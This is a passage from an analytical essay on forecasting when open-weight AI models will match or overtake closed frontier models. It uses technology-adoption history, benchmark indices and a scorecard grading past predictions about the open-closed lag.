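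The problem affects forecasts of overtaking the frontier much more than forecasts of matching a fixed level. A specific closed model doesn't improve, so the forecaster divides the gap by the full slope of the open-weight curve. In the example, open-weight models need 6 points to match today's leader, which takes them 2.5 months at the fast rate and 3 months at the slow one.

### Why the range is lopsided

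Suppose the best estimate of the monthly fall in the lag is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.1 and a normal distribution. An estimate one standard error too low means that the crossing comes in 15 months, half the central time. An estimate one standard error too high means that it never comes. The probability that open-weight models have caught up by month *T* is the probability that the true rate is at least 3 ÷ *T*:

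| Months from now | Probability that the curves have met |
|---|---|
| 12 | 7% |
| 24 | 40% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 60 | 69% |
| 120 | 77% |
| Ever | 84% |

Half the probability falls within two and a half years, but only 27 percentage points fall in the next seven and a half years, and 7 points after that. The remaining 16 points are on "never", so the distribution has a median but no average. A single date, such as Dborin's 3 December 2026, doesn't show this spread. The forecaster should give the median and the probability of a crossing by a few chosen dates.

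The price example is asymmetric in the same way, but less so. If the logarithm of price falls by 0.105 a year, with a standard error of 0.021, the 95% range runs from 4.7 to 10.8 years, or from 1.9 years before the central estimate to 4.2 years after it. Both calculations leave out future shocks, which would widen the ranges. Shocks such as a long lull in closed releases can also cause a brief crossing when the trends imply no crossing.

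### S-curves and their ceilings

Straight lines assume that each technology keeps its pace. The best-known alternative is the S-curve, which Richard Foster applied to competition between technologies in 1986. On this theory a technology improves slowly while engineers learn to master it, quickly once researchers and money arrive, and slowly again as it nears a limit. A newer technology, still on the steep part of its own curve, can then pass it. Analysts often use the logistic formula:

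performance = M ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the year in which the technology reaches half of it, and k sets the steepness.

Early data provide very little information about a capability curve's ceiling. Take two invented technologies that follow logistic curves with a growth rate of k = 0.5. The first has a ceiling of 100 and reaches half of it in year 10, and the second has a ceiling of 200 and reaches half of it in year 11.4. In year 5 they perform at 7.6 and 7.8, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 15 they are at 92 and 172. If a rival stays at 120, the second technology passes it in year 12, while the first never reaches it.

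The historical record doesn't favour smooth S-curves either. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) covers 36 technologies in seven markets, including lighting, computer memory, monitors and painkillers. The sample includes every technology that companies had ever sold in those markets, so it is less biased towards successes than the solar and battery records. Most of the technologies went through long periods without improvement, followed by spurts, rather than improving along a steady line or an S-curve.

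In 55% of cases the new technology passed the leader on the market's main measure of performance. The 55% includes technologies that were already better when they went on sale, so the rate for technologies that start behind, as open-weight models did, should be lower. New firms whose technology started worse than the leader's accounted for only 8% of all overtakings.

These rates transfer poorly to open-weight models, because Sood and Tellis define a technology by its scientific principle. Under that definition, incandescent lamps and LEDs are separate technologies, but open-weight and closed language models would count as one. Open-weight developers can copy the leader's methods directly, which a maker of incandescent lamps could not do with LEDs.

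Some pairs of technologies crossed more than once. In lighting, gas-discharge lamps at first gave more light per watt than the older arc-discharge lamps, then stagnated and lost the lead. After almost 20 years they improved substantially and regained it. Incandescent lamps still led in sales long after both had passed them in performance.

### Leaders that improve when challenged

The contest between LCD and cathode-ray computer monitors was shorter but had the same pattern. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) reports that the resolution of LCD screens passed that of cathode-ray tubes in 1996. Sony kept investing in tubes, which retook the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001, so a forecast of either year could be counted as correct.

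Such comebacks may be the exception. Sood and colleagues studied 25 technologies and found that when more technologies competed in a market, performance improved in smaller steps with longer waits between them. This fits the theory that rivals divide a limited supply of money and researchers. AI may differ, because investment in leading closed developers has grown alongside the competition.

Sood and colleagues also tested how well various curves predict performance. They hid the last five years of data for each technology, up to 2009, fitted the curves to the rest and compared the forecasts with what happened. One curve was their own Step And Wait model, in which performance stays flat for a period and then jumps. It estimates the length of the waits and the size of the jumps from the technology's own history and from the other technologies. The simplest forecast was that performance would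 not change.

| Method | Shape | Median error (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Flat periods and jumps | 0.20 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 |
| Bass (from models of product sales) | S-curve | 0.28 |
| Gompertz (from models of human mortality) | S-curve | 0.31 |
| Exponential (Moore's law) | Steady percentage growth | 0.45 |

Forecasting no change beat all three S-curves and the exponential. Giving the curves extra information, such as the number of competitors, reduced the exponential's error to 0.30, which was still worse than forecasting no change. Step And Wait's error then fell to 0.13, though its designers ran the comparison.

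The result reflects the slow technologies that make up much of the sample. The team estimates that improvements came about 20 years apart for incandescent lamps and less than four years apart for LEDs. For LEDs, even the best of eight models had an error of 1.13, roughly a factor of three. Frontier AI resembles LEDs more than incandescent lamps, so forecasting no change would be a poor choice. But the test is still a reason to distrust a smooth curve that implies a crossing in a particular month, because leading closed developers and open-weight developers both improve in jumps, when they release models.

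### Targets for LED efficiency

LED makers had a detailed public roadmap for performance as well as for price. *Solid-State Lighting* (2012), a research plan from the US Department of Energy (DOE), projects the efficiency of LED packages, meaning the chip in its casing without the electronics and fitting around it. The plan gives cool-white packages 135 lumens per watt in 2011, 164 in 2013 and 235 in 2020, and warm-white packages 98, 129 and 224 for the same years. The final goal for both was 266.

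At the end of 2011, the best warm-white LED package produced 99 lumens per watt, almost exactly as projected. Progress on cool white had stalled, and the best package produced 124, which was 8% less than projected. The projection rose by about 14 lumens per watt a year, so cool white was nine months behind. Within a few months, a new Cree package produced 144 and put cool white back on the projected path. The jump was probably larger than these figures suggest, because makers had begun testing such packages at 85°C instead of 25°C, which normally lowers the result by about a tenth. A forecaster would have expected a long delay by extending the 2011 trend, but would have expected to reach the 2013 target well ahead of time by extending the trend from the first months of 2012.

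The department also changed its view of the final limit. In its March 2010 plan, it expected packages to approach 200 lumens per watt, according to Buildings' *DOE publishes updated R&D plan for solid-state lighting* (2010). Two years later its goal was 266. In 2014 its target was 250, according to LEDinside's *DOE Publishes Updated SSL R&D Plan* (2014). An S-curve with a ceiling of 200 would have implied that LED efficiency gains would slow much sooner than the department expected in 2012.

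The targets for complete products look too cautious. The department aimed for general lighting products to give 112 lumens per watt in warm white by fiscal year 2016, according to Stoddard's *Cost and Efficacy Forecasts For LEDs*. Cree's best ceiling fitting already gave 110 in early 2012, though typical LED bulbs for the home gave only about 70. The department later set a higher goal of more than 200 for whole fittings or lighting systems by 2025, according to Buildings' *US DOE updates the SSL R&D plan for LED and OLED technology* (2016).

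Older lamps were improving too, and DOE warned that this was "further raising the bar" for LEDs. The best ceramic metal halide lamps on sale, used in shops and streetlights, gave 123 lumens per watt, and laboratory versions gave more than 150. On the department's projections, warm-white LED packages would pass 123 about 1.6 years after the 2011 starting point and 150 after about 3.3 years. If the laboratory lamps had gone on sale immediately, they would have delayed the crossing by only 20 months, because LED packages were improving much faster. This comparison favors LEDs, since a finished lamp loses some of the package's efficiency. Closed AI models improve about as fast as their open-weight challengers, so the same relative improvement by the leader could postpone a crossing indefinitely.

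### One scale for benchmarks that wear out

To estimate either slope in AI, a forecaster needs a scale that lasts for years, but developers often saturate a benchmark within months of its release. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched benchmarks together with a formula close to the one CAISI used for single tasks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C (the model's capability) and D (the benchmark's difficulty) correspond to θ and δ in CAISI's formula. The logistic function σ is the same and gives a score between 0 and 100%. The new term, α, measures how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability.

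On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an easy benchmark with α = 4 and difficulty 1, GPT-4 would score 92% and GPT-5 more than 99%. On a hard one with the same α and difficulty 3, they would score 0.4% and 20%. The easy benchmark is useless for ranking models better than GPT-5, as is the hard one for models worse than GPT-4. Models tested on both connect the two sets of scores, so the team can place GPT-4 and its distant successors on the same scale.

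The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Because many sets of numbers would fit equally well, they anchored the scale to one old benchmark, WinoGrande, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its α to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different scale. The formula contains no dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily, but the frontier still rose along a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A rise of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

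Extending the line, Ho and colleagues projected a frontier of about 4.4 units in October 2028. They related capability to the length of tasks a model can complete, and by that measure the projected frontier could complete tasks that take people about 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They describe the projection as a naive forecast that ignores what drives the trend, such as growth in computing power or AI systems that speed up AI research.

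Ho and colleagues tested their forecasting method on past data, starting from September 2024 to make the test as unfavourable as possible. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year, because reasoning models then appeared. When they estimated the date of a break in the trend from the data, it fell in April 2024, with the frontier rising by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Over three years, that difference adds up to about one unit, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The break is uncertain, though, because the same procedure detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

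Ho and colleagues extrapolated the frontier, which closed models held, and made no forecast for open-weight models. Still, their interval shows how hard it would be to predict when the curves cross on this scale. At their central estimate of 0.55 units a year for the frontier, a three-month lag is a gap of 0.14 units. If open-weight models gained 0.605 units a year, 10% faster than that estimate, they would catch up in 30 months. With the same gap and open-weight growth rate, they would catch up in 11 months if the frontier were rising by 0.45 units a year, and never if it were rising by 0.67.

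That calculation treats the two slopes as unrelated, which exaggerates the uncertainty. Reasoning methods improved closed models first and open-weight models a few months later, so the curves tend to bend together. But because of that delay, the gap in points can widen even when the lag in months stays the same. If open-weight models copied every advance exactly four months late, the gap would have been 0.12 units before the 2024 break and 0.23 once both curves had bent. A forecaster who extended that trend would wrongly conclude that open-weight models would keep falling further behind.

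Like other indices, this one hides differences in skill. The fitted formula predicted coding scores that were too low for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

### A gap that reopens with each new kind of model

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) because they think it doesn't follow a single continuous trend. Each era begins when a closed developer turns a research advance into a product and jumps ahead. Competitors then work out how the leader did it and close the gap, which the next advance reopens. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps them catch up.

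In the first era, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 on the team's composite, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 with a score of 86, but by then OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which scored 95.5. The open-weight DeepSeek V3 came close to GPT-4o with 94.1 in December 2024, three months after o1-preview had begun the next era, that of reasoning models.

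The same thing happened in the reasoning era, though the gap at its start was only about a third as large. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not narrow it. By the time the updated DeepSeek R1 closed it, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had extended the frontier.

The halving that Cloutier and colleagues reported depends on the closing time of the first era. That was about 17 months, measured from the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 to the release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The table compares the closing times with the average interval between leading closed-model releases in each era.

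| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that passed it | Closing time | Days between closed releases | Closing time in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 | 2.9 |
| Agents, alternative start | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 | 3.6 |

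Closing times halved, but closed developers also began releasing models faster. Measured in closed releases, the time to catch up did not fall and may have risen. This measure, shown in the last column, is rough because each release may represent less progress now that they come every seven weeks. It still suggests that closing times halved at least partly because the whole industry sped up. Shorter closing times are therefore weak evidence that open-weight models will soon overtake the frontier, since several newer closed models are already on sale by the time open-weight models pass an older one.

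Three eras also can't support a precise forecast for a fourth. A straight line through the logarithms of 17, 8.5 and 4.8 predicts a closing time of 2.5 months. Fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating how much closing times vary, so the 95% range from Student's t distribution extends 12.7 standard errors either side, from 0.8 to 7.9 months. With 6 months as the third closing time instead of 4.8, the prediction rises to 3.4 months and the range runs from about four days to more than seven years. General knowledge about AI companies makes both extremes implausible, but the three closing times don't rule them out. Farmer and Lafond's test of price trends needed at least four yearly changes, and three eras supply only two changes.

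The dates that define an era are also a matter of choice. If the first era began with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, open-weight models took nearly 20 months to close the gap. Cloutier and colleagues start the agent era with Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts consider it the first reliable agent. That judgement draws on months of use, so forecasters may not recognise a new era until well after it has begun.

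Even so, the eras matter for any forecast that relies on a slowly shrinking lag. The first lasted about 18 months, from March 2023 to September 2024, and the second about 14, until November 2025. If new eras arrive at random, once every 16 months on average, there is about a 39% chance of going 15 months without one and about a 15% chance of going 30. A three-month lag that shrinks by 0.1 months each month would need 30 months without a new era to close, so on these rough figures the gap would probably reopen at least once before then.

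## How predictions about open-weight models have turned out

Since at least 2023, people have published predictions about whether open-weight models would catch up, and enough deadlines have passed to check many of them. Open-weight developers reached almost every fixed level that forecasters named. No open-weight model has yet taken outright first place on a broad index, so every forecast that one would overtake closed models has failed or is still open. Some forecasts overestimated how far open-weight models would lag, and others underestimated it.

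### The lag that should have reached zero on 3 December 2026

The prediction with the most exact date came with a warning from its author. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) started from a chart of the Intelligence Index that people were sharing on Twitter about six months before that date. Dborin plotted the lag of open-weight models month by month and found that it had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. A line of best fit reached zero around 3 December. Dborin joked that readers should cash in their pensions and spend the last six months of civilisation on a remote island.

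Dborin then ran the same analysis on 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis had scores, and averaged the lags. The line through the averages was almost flat, at just under five months throughout. Much of the improvement had come in coding, where open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks the lag had grown moderately. Dborin wrote that, depending on the measure, one could predict a crossing by Christmas or a steady five-month lag that might be widening.

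On 3 December, Raschka put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, that week, on 1 December, but it was 175 days behind. Raschka used the Progress Index rather than the Intelligence Index, so this isn't an exact test of the forecast. The result would be the same on either index, because Kimi K3.1 Pro also trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points on the Intelligence Index that week.

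The forecast date also depended heavily on which release was used as the end of the trend line. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open-weight models on the Intelligence Index, gives the lag for each of the 23 that beat every earlier open-weight model. The widest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. For GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, it was 3.4 months. A line from the widest lag to the narrowest reaches zero in September 2026. A line from the widest lag to GLM-5.2's reaches zero in about April 2027, more than half a year later.

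A line drawn through two points is cruder than Dborin's fit, but any trend that starts near the end of 2024 starts at the longest lag on that record. If the lag had only fluctuated around five months with no trend, a forecaster who started from 9.8 months would still have seen a fall and projected it forward.

A forecast of no change would have done better than either of Dborin's lines. The lag in June was 3.4 months, or about 103 days, so that forecast would have missed Raschka's figure by ten days. The line that reached zero missed it by 93 days, and the flat average of just under five months missed it by nearly two months, though Dborin didn't offer the average as a forecast for any one index. The no-change forecast's accuracy is partly luck, because it would have been wrong by more than a month if checked on 4 November, when the lag was 64 days.

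### Questions about a fixed level

Volunteers give probabilities on Metaculus and bet play money on Manifold, and both sites ran questions on whether open-weight developers would match GPT-4. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), which opened on 28 September 2023, asked whether a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 2025. The answer was yes. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4.

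This result was less obvious than it now looks. Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced* reproduces a question that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote in 2024. Its background text says the delay between the best closed model and an open-weight match has been fairly constant since GPT-2, at about two years. Anyone who applied that rule to GPT-4 in 2023 would have expected a match in March 2025, two months too late, and answered no.

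The two-year figure also conflicts with the question's definitions, which measure the delay from the day the closed model is first available to a broad audience. By that rule the delay for GPT-4 was 16 months, and it is nearly two years only if measured from the end of GPT-4's training. The lags measured since then have all been much shorter than two years, but the question is still open because it concerns the delay in 2027.

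The probabilities that these sites display are poor evidence of foresight. The Metaculus forecast stood at 99% when the question closed, but Llama 3.1 405B had been out for months by then, and that number doesn't show what forecasters believed in 2023. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* contest asked an even easier question, whether an open-source model would have GPT-4's capabilities before 2027. Forecasters gave it 99% and it resolved yes, but by most accounts this had already happened.

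Exact criteria helped, but they could not always be applied as written. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* required a higher average than GPT-4 on three benchmarks by the end of 2024, and listed GPT-4's scores as 0.953 on HellaSwag, 0.864 on MMLU and 0.963 on ARC. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.886 on MMLU and 0.969 on ARC. It had no HellaSwag score because of possible contamination, so the market's creator dropped that benchmark and resolved the market yes. Under the original terms, Llama would have needed more than 0.925 on HellaSwag to beat GPT-4's average, which it might well have reached. The models also took MMLU in different formats, with Llama reasoning step by step without worked examples and GPT-4 given some examples.

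At the other extreme, Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* required an open-source model to win on "at least X" major benchmarks, with X to be set later. The market had 73 traders and ended with no result. It also used a later, stronger version of GPT-4 (from November 2023) than the Metaculus question did, so a yes on that question wouldn't have settled this one.

The annual State of AI Report, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which Benaich grades a year later. According to Fortune (2024), one prediction from October 2024 was that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it across a range of benchmarks. The State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* has the narrower "reasoning benchmarks" instead of "benchmarks". DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-preview on several benchmarks in January 2025, and an updated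 R1 passed it on Cloutier and colleagues' composite that May, well within the twelve months.

The prediction should count as correct, but a strict grader could object. Only o1-preview and o1-mini were available when Benaich published it, and the full o1 followed in December. On WeirdML, no open-weight model had matched o1 within eleven months of o1-preview's release. Benaich also specified only "a range of" benchmarks, so the grader has to choose which ones count.

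Benaich's team predicted in 2025 that a major AI lab would return to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the US administration. This time they specified what would count. A major lab would have to release, or commit to releasing, a model at or near the frontier and explicitly present the decision as a matter of American competitiveness or policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 did not qualify, because they came out before the prediction and were a tier below the frontier. Traders on Manifold at one point gave the prediction a 15% chance of coming true. Ergo came out after the year had ended and was about six months behind the frontier.

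A more recent Manifold question, *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5*, set a deadline of the end of 2026, and traders put the chance at 86%. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed it on Cloutier and colleagues' composite in April 2026, more than eight months before the deadline. The bar was low, since the criteria required better performance on at least one major category of benchmark.

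### Forecasts about the frontier and the lag

Forecasts about matching a frontier that keeps advancing did worse, and many can't be scored cleanly. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked Metaculus users about several successive years. The question resolved no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled it for 2026. The yes for 1 January 2025 is odd because DeepSeek V3, then the newest open-weight leader, had just set the record for the widest lag on the Intelligence Index. "Frontier" in that question must have meant something looser than the best score at the time.

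In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote that the company expected future Llama models "to become the most advanced in the industry", as quoted by TIME. The quoted sentence doesn't specify an index or a year, so the prediction can't strictly fail. But Llama 4 Maverick did not narrow the gap to the closed reasoning models, and by February 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese.

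In November 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about a year. TIME's account of their report added that the gap could shrink further if Meta released Llama 4 openly. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the same report found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and predicted that the gap would close rapidly. The gap did narrow, but because of DeepSeek, which released R1 less than three months after the report. Someone following only Meta's models would have concluded in April 2025 that the forecast had failed.

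The size of the improvement is harder to judge because part of the apparent fall in the lag comes from a change of method. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of about three months, three quarters less than the one-year estimate from a year earlier. But that average went back to January 2023, so it covered much of the same period as the earlier estimate.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the bolder claim that open-source AI would soon be unbeatable. The deadline for Manifold's market on the claim, *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?*, was the end of 2025. Traders discussed two ways it could come true. Open-source models might fill the leaderboards, with the successors of GPT-4 and Claude far behind, or they might take most of what businesses spend on running AI models. One trader bet against it when the price stood at 14%. Open-source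 models clearly didn't fill the leaderboards, and they didn't take most of the spending either. In April 2026, Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, still described OpenAI and Anthropic as having a massive lead over open-weight models in business adoption.

Manifold traders gave a 72% chance that open-source AI would remain at least a year behind, a question drawn from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025. The longest general estimate of the gap from 2026 is eight to ten months, on private benchmarks, so the forecast looks wrong for models the public can use. It might still be right for closed developers' unreleased models, which outsiders can't measure. In the same list of questions, traders gave open-source AI a 34% chance of "winning" by 2028. The two probabilities add up to more than 100%, so traders must either have taken "win" to mean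 something other than equal capability or misjudged one of the questions.

The main argument for expecting open-weight developers to fall further behind was that they had less computing power. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, had expected that advantage to widen the lag. Instead, his *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the lag was holding steady at about six months, and forecasts that a lag of six to nine months is by far the most likely future. Lambert helps to build open models at the research institute Ai2 and promotes them, so this forecast went against his own interest.

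By mid-2026 Lambert had turned this view into a list of predictions on Interconnects. One was that open-weight developers would keep pace on established benchmarks, and their record since then supports this. Lambert also expected American closed developers to draw clearly ahead, partly because they can learn from how customers use their products, but the Progress Index showed no sign of this by December. Lambert also predicted that Chinese developers would run short of funding, perhaps later in 2026, and that the effect on their models would show three to nine months afterwards. It is too early to judge that prediction, because even if the money had run short in October, a weaker model might not have appeared until the middle of 2027.

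### Claims made after Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and people revised their estimates within days. A week before the launch, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", a line The Decoder quoted in its coverage of the launch, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. The prediction is still correct if "truly" means first place, because Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index. But SemiAnalysis's own composite, published in August, ranked Kimi K3 ahead of Claude Fable 5, one of the two models the firm treated as the closed frontier.

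By contrast, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said on 17 July that America's commanding lead was gone. The article reported that Kimi K3 had caught up with models that had defined the frontier weeks earlier, and that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in LMArena's front-end coding test. The first result compares Kimi K3 with an earlier frontier and the second covers only one skill, so neither shows that the lead had disappeared.

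The policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk wrote on 18 July that the conventional lag of six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Raschka's figure for Kimi K3 is 95 days, or nearly 14 weeks, counted from the release of the weights. Moonshot had promised the weights for 27 July, so a count from the launch would give about 12 weeks. Both figures are shorter than the conventional lag, but much longer than what most readers would understand by "weeks".

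Other observers were more cautious than Raschka. In July Interconnects reduced the debated lag of six to nine months to perhaps three to five, a range that just includes Raschka's 95 days. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. Mowshowitz suspected that its benchmark scores overstated its ability, partly because Moonshot ran all the benchmarks at maximum effort. Mowshowitz's estimate discounts indices, so an index can't refute it, and the lags on private benchmarks give it some support.

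Moonshot's benchmark results for its open-weight model Kimi K3 support different conclusions depending on which model is treated as the frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts the wins on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and finds that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 therefore won on most of the tests if GPT-5.6 Sol is the frontier, but lost on about two thirds if Claude Fable 5 is.

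In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the narrower claim that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared that claim with the launch of Kimi K3 ten weeks later, but a general-purpose launch doesn't test a claim about cyberattacks. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, and in October Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven, so the lower end of Amodei's range held up and the upper end now looks too long.

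### The scorecard

The table gives each prediction's outcome as of early December 2026. The last column shows whether the original wording was precise enough to determine that outcome.

| Made | Prediction | Basis | Outcome | Precise enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Open-weight match for GPT-4 before 2025 (Metaculus) | Forecasters' votes | Right, with about five months to spare | Yes |
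| July 2024 | Llama to become the most advanced (Zuckerberg) | Company plans | Not so far | No date or index |
| 2024 | Open-source AI "unbeatable" by the end of 2025 (LeCun) | Opinion | Wrong | Only after traders defined it |
| October 2024 | Open-source model to surpass o1 (State of AI Report) | Opinion | Right on most readings | Mostly |
| November 2024 | Gap to close rapidly (Epoch AI) | Measured lags | Right on direction, through DeepSeek and not Llama 4 | Direction only |
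| February 2026 | Lag to stay at six to nine months (Lambert) | Observed pattern | Too long on public indices, about right on private tests | No index named |
| June 2026 | Lag to reach zero on 3 December (Dborin) | Line fitted to one index | Wrong by 93 days | Yes |
| July 2026 | Gap now "a matter of weeks" (Fedasiuk) | Kimi K3's launch results | About 14 weeks | No |
| July 2026 | Gap now three to five months (Interconnects) | Kimi K3's launch results | Just over three months | Roughly |

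### Why some predictions failed

The failed predictions shared several faults, and Dborin's post displayed two of them on purpose. It relied on a single index, in which one fast-improving skill, coding, could pull down the whole trend line, and it fitted the trend from an unusual starting point. The two-year rule in Carlini's question has a similar weakness because it treats a few past delays as a constant. The rule would already have been wrong about GPT-4 when it was written.

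Several of the July 2026 claims treated a fixed level as if it were the frontier, which keeps moving. Lambert had noted in February, when people were discussing GLM-5, that this kind of excitement returns every four to six months.

Forecasters who named a fixed level and allowed plenty of time did well. The Metaculus question on GPT-4 gave open-weight developers more than 21 months from GPT-4's release, and they needed about 16. The question on Opus 4.5 gave them about 13 months, and they needed about 5. Benaich's prediction about o1 gave them a year, and they needed between 4 and 9 months. Once the usual lag had dropped to a few months, a deadline a year away was generous, so success at this kind of question reflects the choice of deadline more than skill.

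Forecasts that the lag would stay roughly the same also did well. Lambert's broad picture of perpetual catch-up held up, although the range of months Lambert gave was too long compared with public indices. Forecasts that extended a trend in the lag, such as Dborin's headline, did badly. This agrees with the hindcasts by Sood and colleagues, in which a forecast of no change beat the smooth curves. The support for forecasting no change is weak, though, because a no-change forecast made in 2024 would have missed the large fall in the lag that came with DeepSeek R1.

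The whole record is too short to establish much. The correct forecasts about fixed levels cover only three events (open-weight models matching GPT-4, o1-preview and Opus 4.5), because several of the questions were about GPT-4. Forecasters who were right only 37% of the time would still get all three right about one time in twenty. Forecasters may also look better than they are because people tend to write questions about levels that already seem within reach.

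The absence of an open-weight leader is similarly uninformative. None of the 17 models that have led Epoch AI's index since GPT-4, about five a year, was open-weight. If each new leader had a 16% chance of being open-weight, independently of the others, 17 closed leaders in a row would still occur about once in twenty tries. With five new leaders a year, that would mean a 58% chance of at least one open-weight leader in a year. The true chance is probably lower, because the companies that lead tend to keep leading, so new leaders aren't independent. But the record alone doesn't rule out FutureSearch's estimate of a 35 to 45% chance that an open-weight model will reach first place in 2027, or an estimate close to zero.

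## Events that break a trend

Past lags help predict future ones only while the conditions that produced them continue. Statisticians call a lasting change in those conditions a structural break. In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model of technology prices, an ordinary shock leaves the drift unchanged. A break changes the drift or the usual size of the shocks, or moves the price much further than past shocks would suggest. Forecasters often can't tell a shock from a break until years later, because either could cause a single bad year.

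### Three breaks in energy and lighting

Manufacturers make most solar cells from polysilicon, a highly purified form of silicon. In the mid-2000s Germany, and later Spain, guaranteed generous prices for solar power, and demand for panels outgrew the world's polysilicon plants. The spot price of polysilicon rose from roughly $30 a kilogram to more than $400 in 2008. Solar module prices stayed at about $3.50 to $4.00 a watt from 2004 to 2008, even though manufacturers kept improving their factories. Then new polysilicon plants opened and demand weakened, and module prices fell to about $2 a watt in 2009.

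The shortage delayed the fall in solar module prices but left the long-run rate about the same. At that rate, 10% a year, a module that cost $3.75 in 2004 would have cost $2.21 in 2009, close to the actual price. A forecaster who measured the drift from 2004 to 2008 would have found none and might have concluded that solar had stopped getting cheaper.

The shock to battery prices was smaller. BloombergNEF's average pack price rose by 7% in 2022, to $151 per kilowatt-hour, the first increase since its survey began in 2010. Lithium prices had risen about tenfold in under two years. BloombergNEF moved its forecast date for reaching $100 from 2024 to 2026. If prices normally fall by 12% a year, a 7% rise in one year sets the trend back by about a year and a half, which accounts for most of the two-year delay.

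In lighting, governments caused the break deliberately. The European Union removed traditional 100-watt bulbs from sale in 2009 and most other incandescent bulbs by 2012. A 2007 US law set efficiency standards that ruled out ordinary 60-watt bulbs from 2014. The cheapest similar bulb was then a halogen at about $2, compared with about 50 cents for a traditional bulb. An LED equivalent cost about $19 in late 2013. If its price fell at a continuous rate of 28% a year, the slowest that Gerke and colleagues measured, it would match a 50-cent bulb after about 13 years and a $2 bulb after about 8. At that rate, the US law brought parity on purchase price forward by almost five years by raising the price that LEDs had to match.

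Lawmakers usually announce such rules years ahead, but governments can reverse them. The US law provided for a stricter standard from 2020. The Department of Energy blocked it in 2019, restored it under a new administration in 2022 and began full enforcement in 2023.

### A developer has to publish

Forecasts about open-weight models also depend on what a few companies decide, because a company that trains a model as good as the frontier may never publish its weights. A company that learns to make cheap solar panels, by contrast, will normally sell them.

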